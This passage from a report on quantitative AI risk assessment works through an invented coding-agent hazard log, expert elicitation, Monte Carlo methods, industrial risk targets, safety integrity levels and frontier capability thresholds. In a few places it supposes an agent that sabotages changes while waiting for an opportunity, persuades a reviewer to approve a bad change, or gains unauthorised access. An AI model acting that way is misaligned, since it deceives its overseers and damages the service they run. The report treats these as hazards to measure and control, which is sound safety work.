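The assumption that faults are independent is doubtful, because every change comes from the same model. One misunderstanding might produce ten dangerous changes in a single week, once a decade. The average would still be one a year, but about nine years in ten would be clean, so a clean year would tell the company much less. A record of honest mistakes also says almost nothing about sabotage, since an agent that waits for a good opportunity has no steady rate. The log should therefore state what the estimate rests on, as in these invented additions to the entry:

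| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | One dangerous change a year before any barrier |
| Range | 0.1 to 10 a year |
| Basis | 100,000 changes a year; experts put the chance of a dangerous fault at 1 in 100,000 per change |
| Assumptions | Model version stays the same; faults are independent; no evidence on sabotage |
| What would narrow the range | A count of dangerous faults that the check and the reviewers caught |

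### Asking experts and combining their answers

When records are too short, analysts turn to structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know the subject. Murray and colleagues use a version of the Delphi method. Each expert first works alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their level of confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. The experts also write down their reasons. A facilitator then brings them together to discuss where they disagree, and each expert privately gives a final set of numbers.

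Analysts turn each set of numbers into a distribution. For quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the number of attackers, SaferAI, the organisation behind this work, uses a curve called the PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the company treated 0.1 and 10 as absolute limits and one a year as the most likely value, the mean would be 14.1 / 6, or 2.35 dangerous changes a year. The mean is more than twice the most likely value because the range extends much further above one than below it. If the company records only one number in the log, it should therefore state whether that number is the mean or the most likely value.

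The next step is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution for the overall risk, which analysts can use to find the mean or the chance of exceeding a given loss.

The width of that distribution depends heavily on whether the errors are correlated. If a model multiplies four quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and the errors are independent, some overestimates cancel some underestimates. The product is then uncertain by a factor of about 100 either way, assuming, as is usual, that the logarithms follow a bell curve. If all four errors always point in the same direction, the factor is 10,000. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume independence, even though a language model that is good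 at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others. Modelling the correlations is laborious because ten quantities form 45 pairs. The SaferAI team preserves some of the correlations by drawing all the values in each simulated run from the same expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together.

A Bayesian network makes such links explicit in a diagram. Arrows show which quantities depend on which, and each quantity has conditional probabilities attached. In the coding agent's network, arrows could run from the model version to both the rate of faults and the chance that the automated check misses one. If engineers then learned that the new version makes unusual mistakes, they could update both estimates at once. However, someone has to supply the probabilities, and a yes-or-no quantity that depends on ten other yes-or-no quantities needs 1,024 of them. Standard networks also cannot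 contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

### What researchers have estimated so far

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published attempt at such an estimate. An earlier study by the same group had used experts to link one benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to a single quantity in a risk model. The new report contains nine complete models, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

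The team first used crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. It then asked how the quantities would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI that could solve a given benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team compared the no-AI baseline with the best AI of October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that can solve the hardest tasks in both sets. A newer model's scores can go into the same network, but once a model solves every task, the benchmarks cannot measure further gains in ability.

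Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. This scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, one for each of ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

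With the AI of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven scenarios and fell in two: state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and they tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the mean. The second reason is a flaw in the method, and the team found signs of it in several scenarios where the total risk rose, so the true increases there could be larger than reported.

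The uncertainty is wide in the scenario that both human experts and a language model estimated. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the experts' figure for the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the model's. The experts' mean increase also lay above the middle half of their own distribution, so a few very high possibilities dominated it.

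The human experts were not consistently good at judging their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should normally give a wide range. For each expert, the team calculated the correlation between this distance and the width of the range, and the results ran from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

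The team's treatment of conditional probability is also questionable. They asked experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous step, and treated this as the probability given success at every earlier step. The two are the same only if success at one step guarantees success at all the earlier ones. That guarantee can fail because, according to the report, the steps need not follow the order of the attack. The error may be small in practice, since an expert asked about a late step probably pictures an attack that has got that far.

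Murray and colleagues recommend using the estimates for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first, and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. This seems right, because when two groups of estimators differ by a factor of ten, their numbers can't be used to tell whether a risk is below a target.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) ask for less precise estimates. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and the areas of life it could affect. They then trace paths forwards from these features to harm and backwards from the harm. They estimate likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows. They place their estimates in bands that span orders of magnitude,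 and use a matrix to combine likelihood and severity into ten levels of risk. If each band covered a factor of ten, the coding agent's range of 0.1 to 10 would fill two of them. Murray and colleagues object that the method can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

Other researchers have estimated narrower quantities. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used more than 12,000 real cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks. They asked how much AI reduces the resources needed for an attack's bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of the attack's resources. Righetti (2025), and Halstead and Righetti (2025), worked out how much a hypothetical result in a test of novices' laboratory skills would raise the probability of a deliberately caused epidemic.

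In 2026, Jackson and another group of colleagues proposed a Bayesian network that includes defences and estimates whether AI-enabled cyber threats have crossed a set level of risk. The survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a larger panel than earlier work, asking 272 experts how likely each level of harm was over five years for each listed risk under two scenarios. A larger panel reduces the influence of any one person's errors, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the panel shares.

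The field is small, and reviewers often assess their own work. Murray and Wisakanto both co-wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which calls Wisakanto's method "robust and defensible". None of these models has yet been tested against the catastrophic outcomes it describes.

### The case against numbers

The most basic complaint is that frontier AI has no base rates, meaning records of how often the harm has happened before. The evidence varies widely by subject. Cybersecurity has decades of incident data, though attackers rarely report their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity has no comparable database, so experts must reason about attacks that have never occurred. The absence of attacks still provides weak evidence, because it puts an upper limit on how common they can be. For loss of control over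 an AI system, even a rough historical parallel is hard to find.

Jackson and colleagues add that the baseline is disappearing. As attackers adopt AI for everyday work, researchers will no longer be able to observe what they would have achieved without it and will have to run experiments to find out.

The coding agent is an easier case than any of these because it produces 270 changes a day, and engineers can count the faults in them. A company that says it has no data on its agent's errors has probably not looked for them.

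Adversaries raise a different problem because, unlike failing hardware, they look for ways round new defences. A risk model usually captures one route of attack against one set of defences at one moment. The SaferAI models leave out improvements in defence, on the grounds that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. Leaving these out could make the estimates too high, while an attack route that nobody has modelled could make them too low. For the coding agent, this problem affects estimates of sabotage far more than estimates of ordinary error, so the company should not use a well-supported rate for one as the rate for the other.

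Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to what happens outside the test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from Oxford, notes that capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. The SaferAI team had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, or tricking people into helping an attacker, so it used scores on software tasks for that as well. Its experts estimated how those scores relate to harm, and nobody has the data to check their estimates. A coding benchmark has the same weakness for the company's purposes. An agent that solves 95% of test tasks might fail harmlessly on the other 5% or occasionally make a mistake that takes down the service, and the score does not distinguish between these cases.

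Lastly, critics worry about false precision. A figure such as "2.35 dangerous changes a year" looks like a measurement even when it was calculated from three guesses. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper doubted that detailed models are worth building when there is little data, because each added step needs another number with little evidence behind it. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell how many poorly supported numbers went into it.

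These are good reasons to distrust a particular number, but they do not show that the company can do without one. If it lets the agent keep working, it is assuming that dangerous changes are rare enough for its safeguards to handle. That assumption is an estimate, and it is harder to challenge if nobody has written it down. Murray and colleagues similarly note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the rise does not happen, everyone can see the mistake, but a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is compatible with almost any result.

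This defence works best for events that happen often enough to count. If the company predicts one dangerous change a year and finds four in the first six months, its estimate was probably too low. No one can test a forecast of a global catastrophe this way, and the purpose of the forecast is to help prevent the catastrophe. Researchers can still check parts of the model behind such a forecast, for example by comparing its estimate of how much AI helps novices with the result of a controlled experiment. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the answer. In the coding agent's calculation, the number of changes is nearly certain, so further work should go into estimating the chance of a fault, which is less certain.

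How good a risk estimate needs to be also depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still identify the same safeguard, out of three, as the most helpful. That agreement is useful for setting priorities, unless the models rely on the same experts or the same language model, in which case they may share the same mistake. Showing that a system is safe enough is harder. Most AI risk models cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so workshop participants suggested treating many of the models' results as lower bounds, and a low lower bound does not show that the risk is low.

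The company can partly avoid this problem by estimating the agent's fault rate from a count of all the dangerous changes it finds, whatever caused them. This count includes faults from causes missing from the company's log. Adding up only the listed causes would leave those faults out and make the estimate too low. The count still misses faults that nobody has noticed and rare causes that have not yet occurred.

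### When a rating serves better

Many organisations use ordinal ratings, which rank risks without measuring how far apart they are. A common form is a matrix of likelihood against severity, each rated from low to high. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, accept that numerical estimates are not always feasible or appropriate. They cite the UK's semi-quantitative National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one matrix, with categories based on standard scoring rules and probability bands.

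Ratings are useful for a first pass through a hazard log, which may have dozens of entries, because the company needs to know which ones deserve a detailed model before it spends weeks on any of them. Ratings also suit hazards for which experts cannot agree even on the order of magnitude, such as the chance that the agent persuades a reviewer to approve a bad change. By rating such a hazard "possible, severe, low confidence", the company reports about as much as it knows.

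Some harms are also hard to measure on a common scale. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and violations of human rights as examples and warn that even ratings may not capture them well. The survey of 272 experts covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms. According to its report, comparing them requires judgements such as how many deaths are equivalent to the systematic suppression of voters. Converting every harm to dollars would require the same judgements but make them harder to see.

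But ratings have flaws that are easy to overlook. The coding agent's fault is extremely rare per change but expected about once a year, so one engineer could fairly call it "very unlikely" and another "likely", depending on whether they rate it per change or per year. Ratings also cannot be added together. A hundred hazards that each deserve the grade "rare" may together cause an accident every few years, and the matrix would not show this. Engineers also cannot multiply "unlikely" by "usually caught" and compare the result with a numerical risk target.

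The company should use a number with a range for the faulty configuration change. It has a count of changes and a fault rate it can investigate, and it will need to calculate the combined effect of its safeguards. For sabotage, a rating would be a reasonable placeholder until someone has evidence to support a more precise estimate.

### What remains unsolved

Ziosi and colleagues list three open problems in estimating the likelihood and severity of harm from frontier AI. The first is how to make risk models comprehensive, including how risks affect each other. They regard this as a lack of scientific consensus, so better compliance with existing standards would not solve it. The coding agent's narrow job makes a comprehensive risk model easier to build, just as it made the hazards easier to list.

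The second problem is giving decision-makers a usable estimate without hiding the uncertainty or the number of ways harm could arise. A single score is easy to compare, but it can lead people to stop asking questions too early. Risk management standards allow several values for one risk, so the company could report its best guess, mean and range together. Managers would then have to choose which value to act on, and with a range of 0.1 to 10, that choice could change the decision.

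The third is how to combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose the company's experts estimate one dangerous change a year, its engineers find none in the first six months, a benchmark suggests that the new model version makes fewer mistakes, and an incident database describes a similar agent that took down another firm's service. All four bear on the rate of dangerous changes. Bayesian methods can combine them, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give a benchmark result or another firm's accident when estimating the rate for this agent. Many incident databases also rely on voluntary reports and tend to include the events that attracted the most attention, which makes them harder to weigh. Until researchers have better ways to set these weights, two careful analysts could record different rates in the log from the same evidence.

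## Setting risk targets and grading criticality

To judge whether its safeguards are good enough, the company needs a risk target as well as its estimate of one dangerous change a year. In this illustrative example, the target is 0.0002 severe outages a year, or a 1 in 5,000 chance in any one year. The company took the figure from British guidelines on industrial accidents.

### Tolerable risk in Britain

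*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), from the regulator HSE, sorts risks into three regions. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. It regards broadly acceptable risks as insignificant and already under control. Between these are tolerable risks, which people put up with for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that someone assesses them properly, reviews them periodically, and keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

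HSE puts the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk for a worker at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, it is 1 in 10,000. For both groups, HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. At a major industrial site, it also regards a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

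HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, construction workers had a 1 in 21,438 chance of dying at work, about a twentieth of the limit. HSE sometimes acts even when a risk is within the limits. In the late 1990s, the public's annual risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is in the broadly acceptable region, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks on their tenants' heating.

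The figure for 50 deaths comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that judgement but warns that it may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam. A cloud outage differs even more from the risks at Canvey Island, so the company needs to justify its 0.0002 separately. HSE's figure is also the highest risk it would tolerate at an industrial site, and the operator would still have to reduce that risk further under ALARP.

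HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the test for this duty from a 1949 court judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and must act unless that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

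Suppose an extra control would halve the frequency of severe outages from 0.0002 to 0.0001 a year. It would save at least 0.0001 × $1 billion, or $100,000 a year on average. If it cost $300,000 a year, the control would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the company would have to adopt the control unless it could show that paying three times the benefit was grossly disproportionate. HSE sets no fixed multiple, but it expects people to accept a larger one when the initial risk is larger.

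Inspectors usually avoid this arithmetic by comparing the controls with recognised good practice. That comparison is less useful for a new technology, which may have no such practice, and HSE does not treat a control as the standard just because a few firms have adopted it. A frontier developer would therefore have to work from first principles more often than a factory owner, and would need a risk estimate to do so.

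### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation engineers set a separate limit for each severity of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists the limits in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on aircraft systems. The table adds the matching software levels from DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, and the number of objectives a developer must meet at each level.

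| Worst effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on safety | No limit | E | 0 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major: distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

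The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the Concorde programme. British officials wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic system failures to stay below one in 10 million per flight hour. Adding up the probabilities of every such failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 of them and gave each an equal share of that probability. The figure therefore applies to one type of failure, and the FAA says it is not a goal for the accident rate.

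The company also has to divide its total risk target among hazards. The example applies the full 0.0002 a year to outages caused by the agent's changes. If nine other hazards could each cause an equally severe outage and each had the same target, the company would be accepting a total of 0.002 a year.

To be certified, an aircraft must meet the probability target and have no single failure that could cause a catastrophe, however improbable. The FAA also does not accept a calculated probability if experience shows that the failure can happen. The agency does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on mistakes by crew or maintenance staff, so engineers and pilots check that the person will notice the warning and have time to act on it. An assessor who followed this approach would not accept a claim that the coding agent's reviewer catches 95% of faults. They would ask whether the reviewer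 can see the fault in the information on the screen, and whether 270 changes a day leave enough time to look.

### From a target to a class

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, turns a target into one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level applies to a safety function, such as shutting a valve when the pressure is too high. Each time the function is needed is a demand. If demands come no more than once a year, engineers grade the function by its average probability of failing on demand. If they come more often, or the function works continuously, engineers grade it by its frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

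| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

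In the coding agent example, a dangerous change is a demand on the barriers, the safeguards that should stop it from becoming an outage. The most that they may fail is

target ÷ demands per year = 0.0002 ÷ 1 = 0.0002

or 2 times in 10,000. The barriers must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, which falls in the SIL 3 band. The answer depends heavily on the estimate of dangerous changes, which ran from 0.1 to 10 a year:

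| Dangerous changes a year | Highest failure probability | Risk reduction | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 in 10,000 | 500 times | SIL 2 |
| 1 | 2 in 10,000 | 5,000 times | SIL 3 |
| 10 | 0.2 in 10,000 | 50,000 times | Hourly scale applies: SIL 3 |

The last row looks odd because the standard switches scales above one demand a year. Dividing the target of 0.0002 by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is in the SIL 3 band however many demands there are. The class doesn't show that the barriers now have to catch all but one in 50,000 dangerous changes, a requirement ten times stricter than in the row above.

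The company's best guess of one a year is exactly on the boundary between the two scales, and its mean estimate of 2.35 is above it. A company that wanted a lower standard of evidence could adopt 0.1 as its estimate and claim that SIL 2 was enough. To prevent this, the log needs to record which value the company used and why.

Strictly, a SIL applies only to a function that electronic equipment carries out, so the automated check could have one but the engineer who reviews the changes could not. The calculation therefore gives the reduction that all the barriers must achieve together, and the company still has to decide how much of it each barrier must provide.

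Car makers follow ISO 26262, which has four grades, from ASIL A to ASIL D, and a category below them for hazards that need only ordinary quality management. Engineers score severity from light injury (S1) to life-threatening or fatal injury (S3), exposure from very rare driving situations (E1) to common ones (E4), and controllability from easy for the driver to handle (C1) to difficult or impossible (C3). Adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table: a total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

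The standard covers injuries in road vehicles, but its idea of controllability suits the coding agent. Suppose a severe outage counted as S3 and the agent's constant stream of changes as E4. If the rollback tool goes down with the service, the on-call engineer can do almost nothing, so controllability is C3 and the grade is D. A rollback tool that worked independently and almost never failed might justify a rating of C1, which would lower the grade to B even if the agent made just as many mistakes.

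### What a higher class demands

A higher class mainly requires stricter evidence. For airborne software at level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also exercise each outcome of every decision, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Under IEC 61508, an independent person can assess a SIL 1 function, but a SIL 4 function needs an assessor from an independent organisation.

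Developers must do the work prescribed for each class because tests alone cannot demonstrate such low failure rates in complex software. The FAA says exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex or highly integrated systems, so it accepts a disciplined development process whose rigour rises with the severity of a failure.

The longest-running criticism of SILs concerns that substitution. A worn valve fails at random, and engineers can estimate its failure rate from thousands of similar valves. Software contains design mistakes, which cause the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. Careful development should leave fewer mistakes, but little evidence connects a particular list of techniques to a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Critics also complain that suppliers advertise a "SIL 3 component" as if the level applied to the part rather than to a function in a particular installation.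 Feakins and colleagues acknowledge "long-standing reservations" about SILs but still think that equivalent standards could help frontier AI.

The reservations are more serious for a language model. The program that runs the model executes nearly the same lines of code whatever the input, so a few prompts could satisfy the rule that tests must reach every statement while revealing almost nothing about the model's behaviour. The company could apply SIL methods to its automated check if the check is ordinary software, but no accepted list of techniques corresponds to SIL 3 for the agent. It would be safer to assume that the agent will sometimes be wrong and to put the strict requirements on the barriers.

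### How capability thresholds differ

Feakins and colleagues think the levels that frontier developers set for themselves may be a counterpart to SILs. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. The table shows levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as of December 2025. OpenAI's levels cover only chemical and biological weapons.

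| Policy | Level | What the model can do | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons | Stronger security and deployment safeguards |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | CBRN-4 | Substantially advance a moderately resourced state's weapons programme | A further upgrade of both |
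| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High | Give novices meaningful help to create known threats | Safeguards before deployment, security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Critical | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or do the full technical work unaided | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | CBRN uplift level 1 | Give people with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Security and deployment safeguards |

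Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a rewritten policy in February 2026, so its rows describe the earlier scheme.

Like a SIL, each level links a grade to a set of precautions. But engineers derive a SIL from how often a harm would occur and how often people will tolerate it, and these levels include neither frequency. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't specify how much risk is small enough. Google DeepMind's "expected harm" comes closest to a measure of risk, but its definition gives no figure for probability or severity.

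*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 0% for expressing its risk tolerance fully in numbers. OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The assessment gave no credit for this description because OpenAI attaches no probability to such harm and does not apply the description to specific risks. The score measures only whether the numbers exist, so it does not show that OpenAI's safeguards are weak.

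A capability threshold also applies to the model as a whole, rather than to a function in a particular use as a criticality class does. A model's CBRN level is the same whether it works in a chat window or on a cloud service, and none of the levels in the table would prompt anyone to look for an outage caused by an accidental error. A more capable model might make fewer dangerous changes. The company therefore needs a criticality class for its agent whether or not the model has crossed a threshold.

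Capability thresholds do have a practical advantage. Developers can test whether a model gives a novice useful help, but they can only roughly estimate how many people will use that help to kill others. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI reflects this by requiring developers to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and making risk estimates optional.

### Proposals for explicit risk thresholds

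Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a way to connect the two approaches. A company would first state how much risk it will accept, for instance by limiting how far an AI system may raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage. It would then build a risk model, find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit, and set its capability threshold there. Day-to-day decisions would rely mainly on the capability threshold, because risk estimates are still unreliable.

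The main attraction of this proposal is consistency. A developer that sets one threshold for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, without estimating either risk, could tolerate far more expected deaths from one than from the other without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also helps keep a company honest, but Koessler and colleagues recognise that the company could respond by lowering its risk estimate. They suggest that outside assessors take part, or that separate assessors each estimate one step of a scenario, so that nobody can manipulate the total.

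A risk threshold must also specify what the risk is compared with. Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark deaths. For the coding agent, the natural baseline is the engineers who used to make the changes. If they made two dangerous changes a year and the agent makes one, the agent has reduced the risk, but the service may still miss its target.

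The baseline is harder to choose for a frontier model. If a developer compares its model with rivals' models already available, the increase in risk may look small, but total risk can rise if every developer reasons this way. A related provision in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

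According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their levels from other industries or countries, and the levels vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British limits for transporting dangerous substances set the acceptable frequency at one in a million a year, while Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels require one in 100 billion. The objective that Buhl and colleagues sketched for frontier AI, one in 10 million, lies between them. Because the limits differ so much, a developer that wanted a lenient one could find a respectable precedent.

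*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with access to the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. A threshold that relies on the phrase "significantly increase" would probably fail this test. A numerical limit is clearer, although evaluators with very different risk estimates would still disagree.

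### Small probabilities of unlimited harm

Some researchers fear that AI could cause human extinction. If the severity of that outcome is infinite, the risk is too, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity. A safeguard would lower the risk only if it reduced the probability to zero, so a company could not use the risk estimate to choose between a careful plan and a reckless one.

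Feakins and colleagues raise this problem and suggest easing it with ALARP, which lets a risk owner stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. But that comparison also fails if the harm is infinite, because any reduction in its probability then has infinite value and no finite cost could be disproportionate. ALARP therefore helps only after someone has put a finite value on the harm.

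Engineers usually avoid the multiplication by giving each severity its own maximum frequency, as the FAA does. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an event that killed all eight billion people alive would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. The figure is finite, but nobody could show that an AI system met it, and HSE intended its criterion only for major industrial sites. The calculation also ignores future generations, whom many people would count.

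HSE also recognises that society may refuse a hazard because its consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are. That would mean forbidding the activity that creates the hazard. A more workable course for a developer that intends to proceed is to set limits on earlier events that it can measure, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access. These limits can reduce the danger, but they do not show that the remaining risk of extinction is acceptable.

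### Who should set the target

The company with the coding agent can decide how much of its own money to risk. But its customers would bear much of the harm from an outage, and some of them might be hospitals whose patients have never heard of the company. British practice gives such people some protection by setting a risk limit ten times stricter for the public than for workers.

Frontier AI developers currently make these decisions themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and the residual risk, and the company's leadership decides whether to deploy. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, because the harm falls on society and companies have strong incentives to find their own risks acceptable. They also encourage companies to experiment with thresholds in the meantime, since a company that releases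 a model has accepted some level of risk even if it never states that level.

Regulators would find the task difficult. Developers know more about what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on potential attackers, so neither has all the information needed to estimate the risk. Setting a limit also involves judgements about the value of a life or of future generations, and technical experts have no special authority on those questions.

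Britain faced a similar argument over nuclear power. HSE disagreed with people who thought that discussing the risks publicly would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone. In February 1988, on Sir Frank Layfield's recommendation, it published a comparison of nuclear and other risks so that the public could judge them. The tolerability of risk is still central to the decisions of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Frontier developers could start the same discussion by publishing the frequency of harm they consider tolerable, even before a regulator has the power to set it.

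## Turning hazards into safety requirements and tests

A target of 0.0002 severe outages a year means the company's barriers may miss at most 2 in 10,000 dangerous changes. The company also takes three constraints from the hazard log: keep harmful changes off the service, detect and reverse any that get through before they spread, and restore service without relying on failed servers. Nobody can test "restore service" until someone has decided how quickly it must happen, how often it may fail and whose job it is.

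### From a constraint to a requirement

A constraint from the STPA analysis specifies only a state to avoid or restore. A safety requirement adds the circumstances in which it applies, an event that someone can observe, and a limit. In the example, the constraint on restoring service could become: "When a dangerous change has spread, every server must be back on its previous settings within ten minutes, in at least 90% of cases." An engineer can test this by planting a faulty change on a copy of the service and recording how long recovery takes.

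The company then assigns the requirement to a component or a person. The on-call engineer might notice the fault late or have to wait for permission, so the company assigns it to software that monitors error rates and rolls back without needing approval. If it had chosen the engineer, it would have needed to provide a clearer dashboard and the authority to act alone.

A new control can bring new hazards. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives an example from the development of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. If engineers put a fire suppression system in an electronics bay, they must then analyse how that system could fail. Automatic rollback could likewise undo a good change, so it also needs a limit on false alarms. Engineers repeat the analysis until the requirements stop changing.

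Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish requirements validation, which checks whether the requirements would control the hazards if the system met them, from verification, which checks whether the system meets them. They write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis (checking code without running it) and testing. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation and the steps that provide its inputs. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for instance, the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Their general claim is sweeping, and they give no accident figures to support it, but it is a good reason to question the requirements before counting test results.

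The coding agent's requirements could fail in the same way. A faulty setting might corrupt customer records without raising the error rate, so automatic rollback would never start. Restoring the old settings would not repair the records either. Testers who planted only faults that crash servers would still record a pass on every requirement.

The "guaranteed safe" AI proposal combines a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Bloomfield and Rushby say most other AI frameworks rely on weaker methods, but they object that this one covers only three of the eight steps in their account of safety engineering. It omits hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall safety case, the steps they regard as most difficult and most prone to failure.

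### Four barriers and their limits

The company divides the work among four barriers. The table traces each constraint on hazard H-01 to a test, with illustrative limits and a 95% confidence level.

| Constraint | Requirement | Allocated to | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep harmful changes off the service | R-1: miss at most 10% of dangerous changes | Automated checks | Submit planted changes | No misses in 29 |
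| Keep harmful changes off the service | R-2: approve at most 20% | Second engineer | Mix planted changes into the review queue | No approvals in 14 |
| Detect and reverse before they spread | R-3: let at most 5% past the first servers | Staged rollout | Release planted changes on a copy of the service | None spread in 59 |
| Restore service without failed servers | R-4: miss the ten-minute limit in at most 10% of cases | Automatic rollback | Spread planted changes across the copy | None late in 29 |
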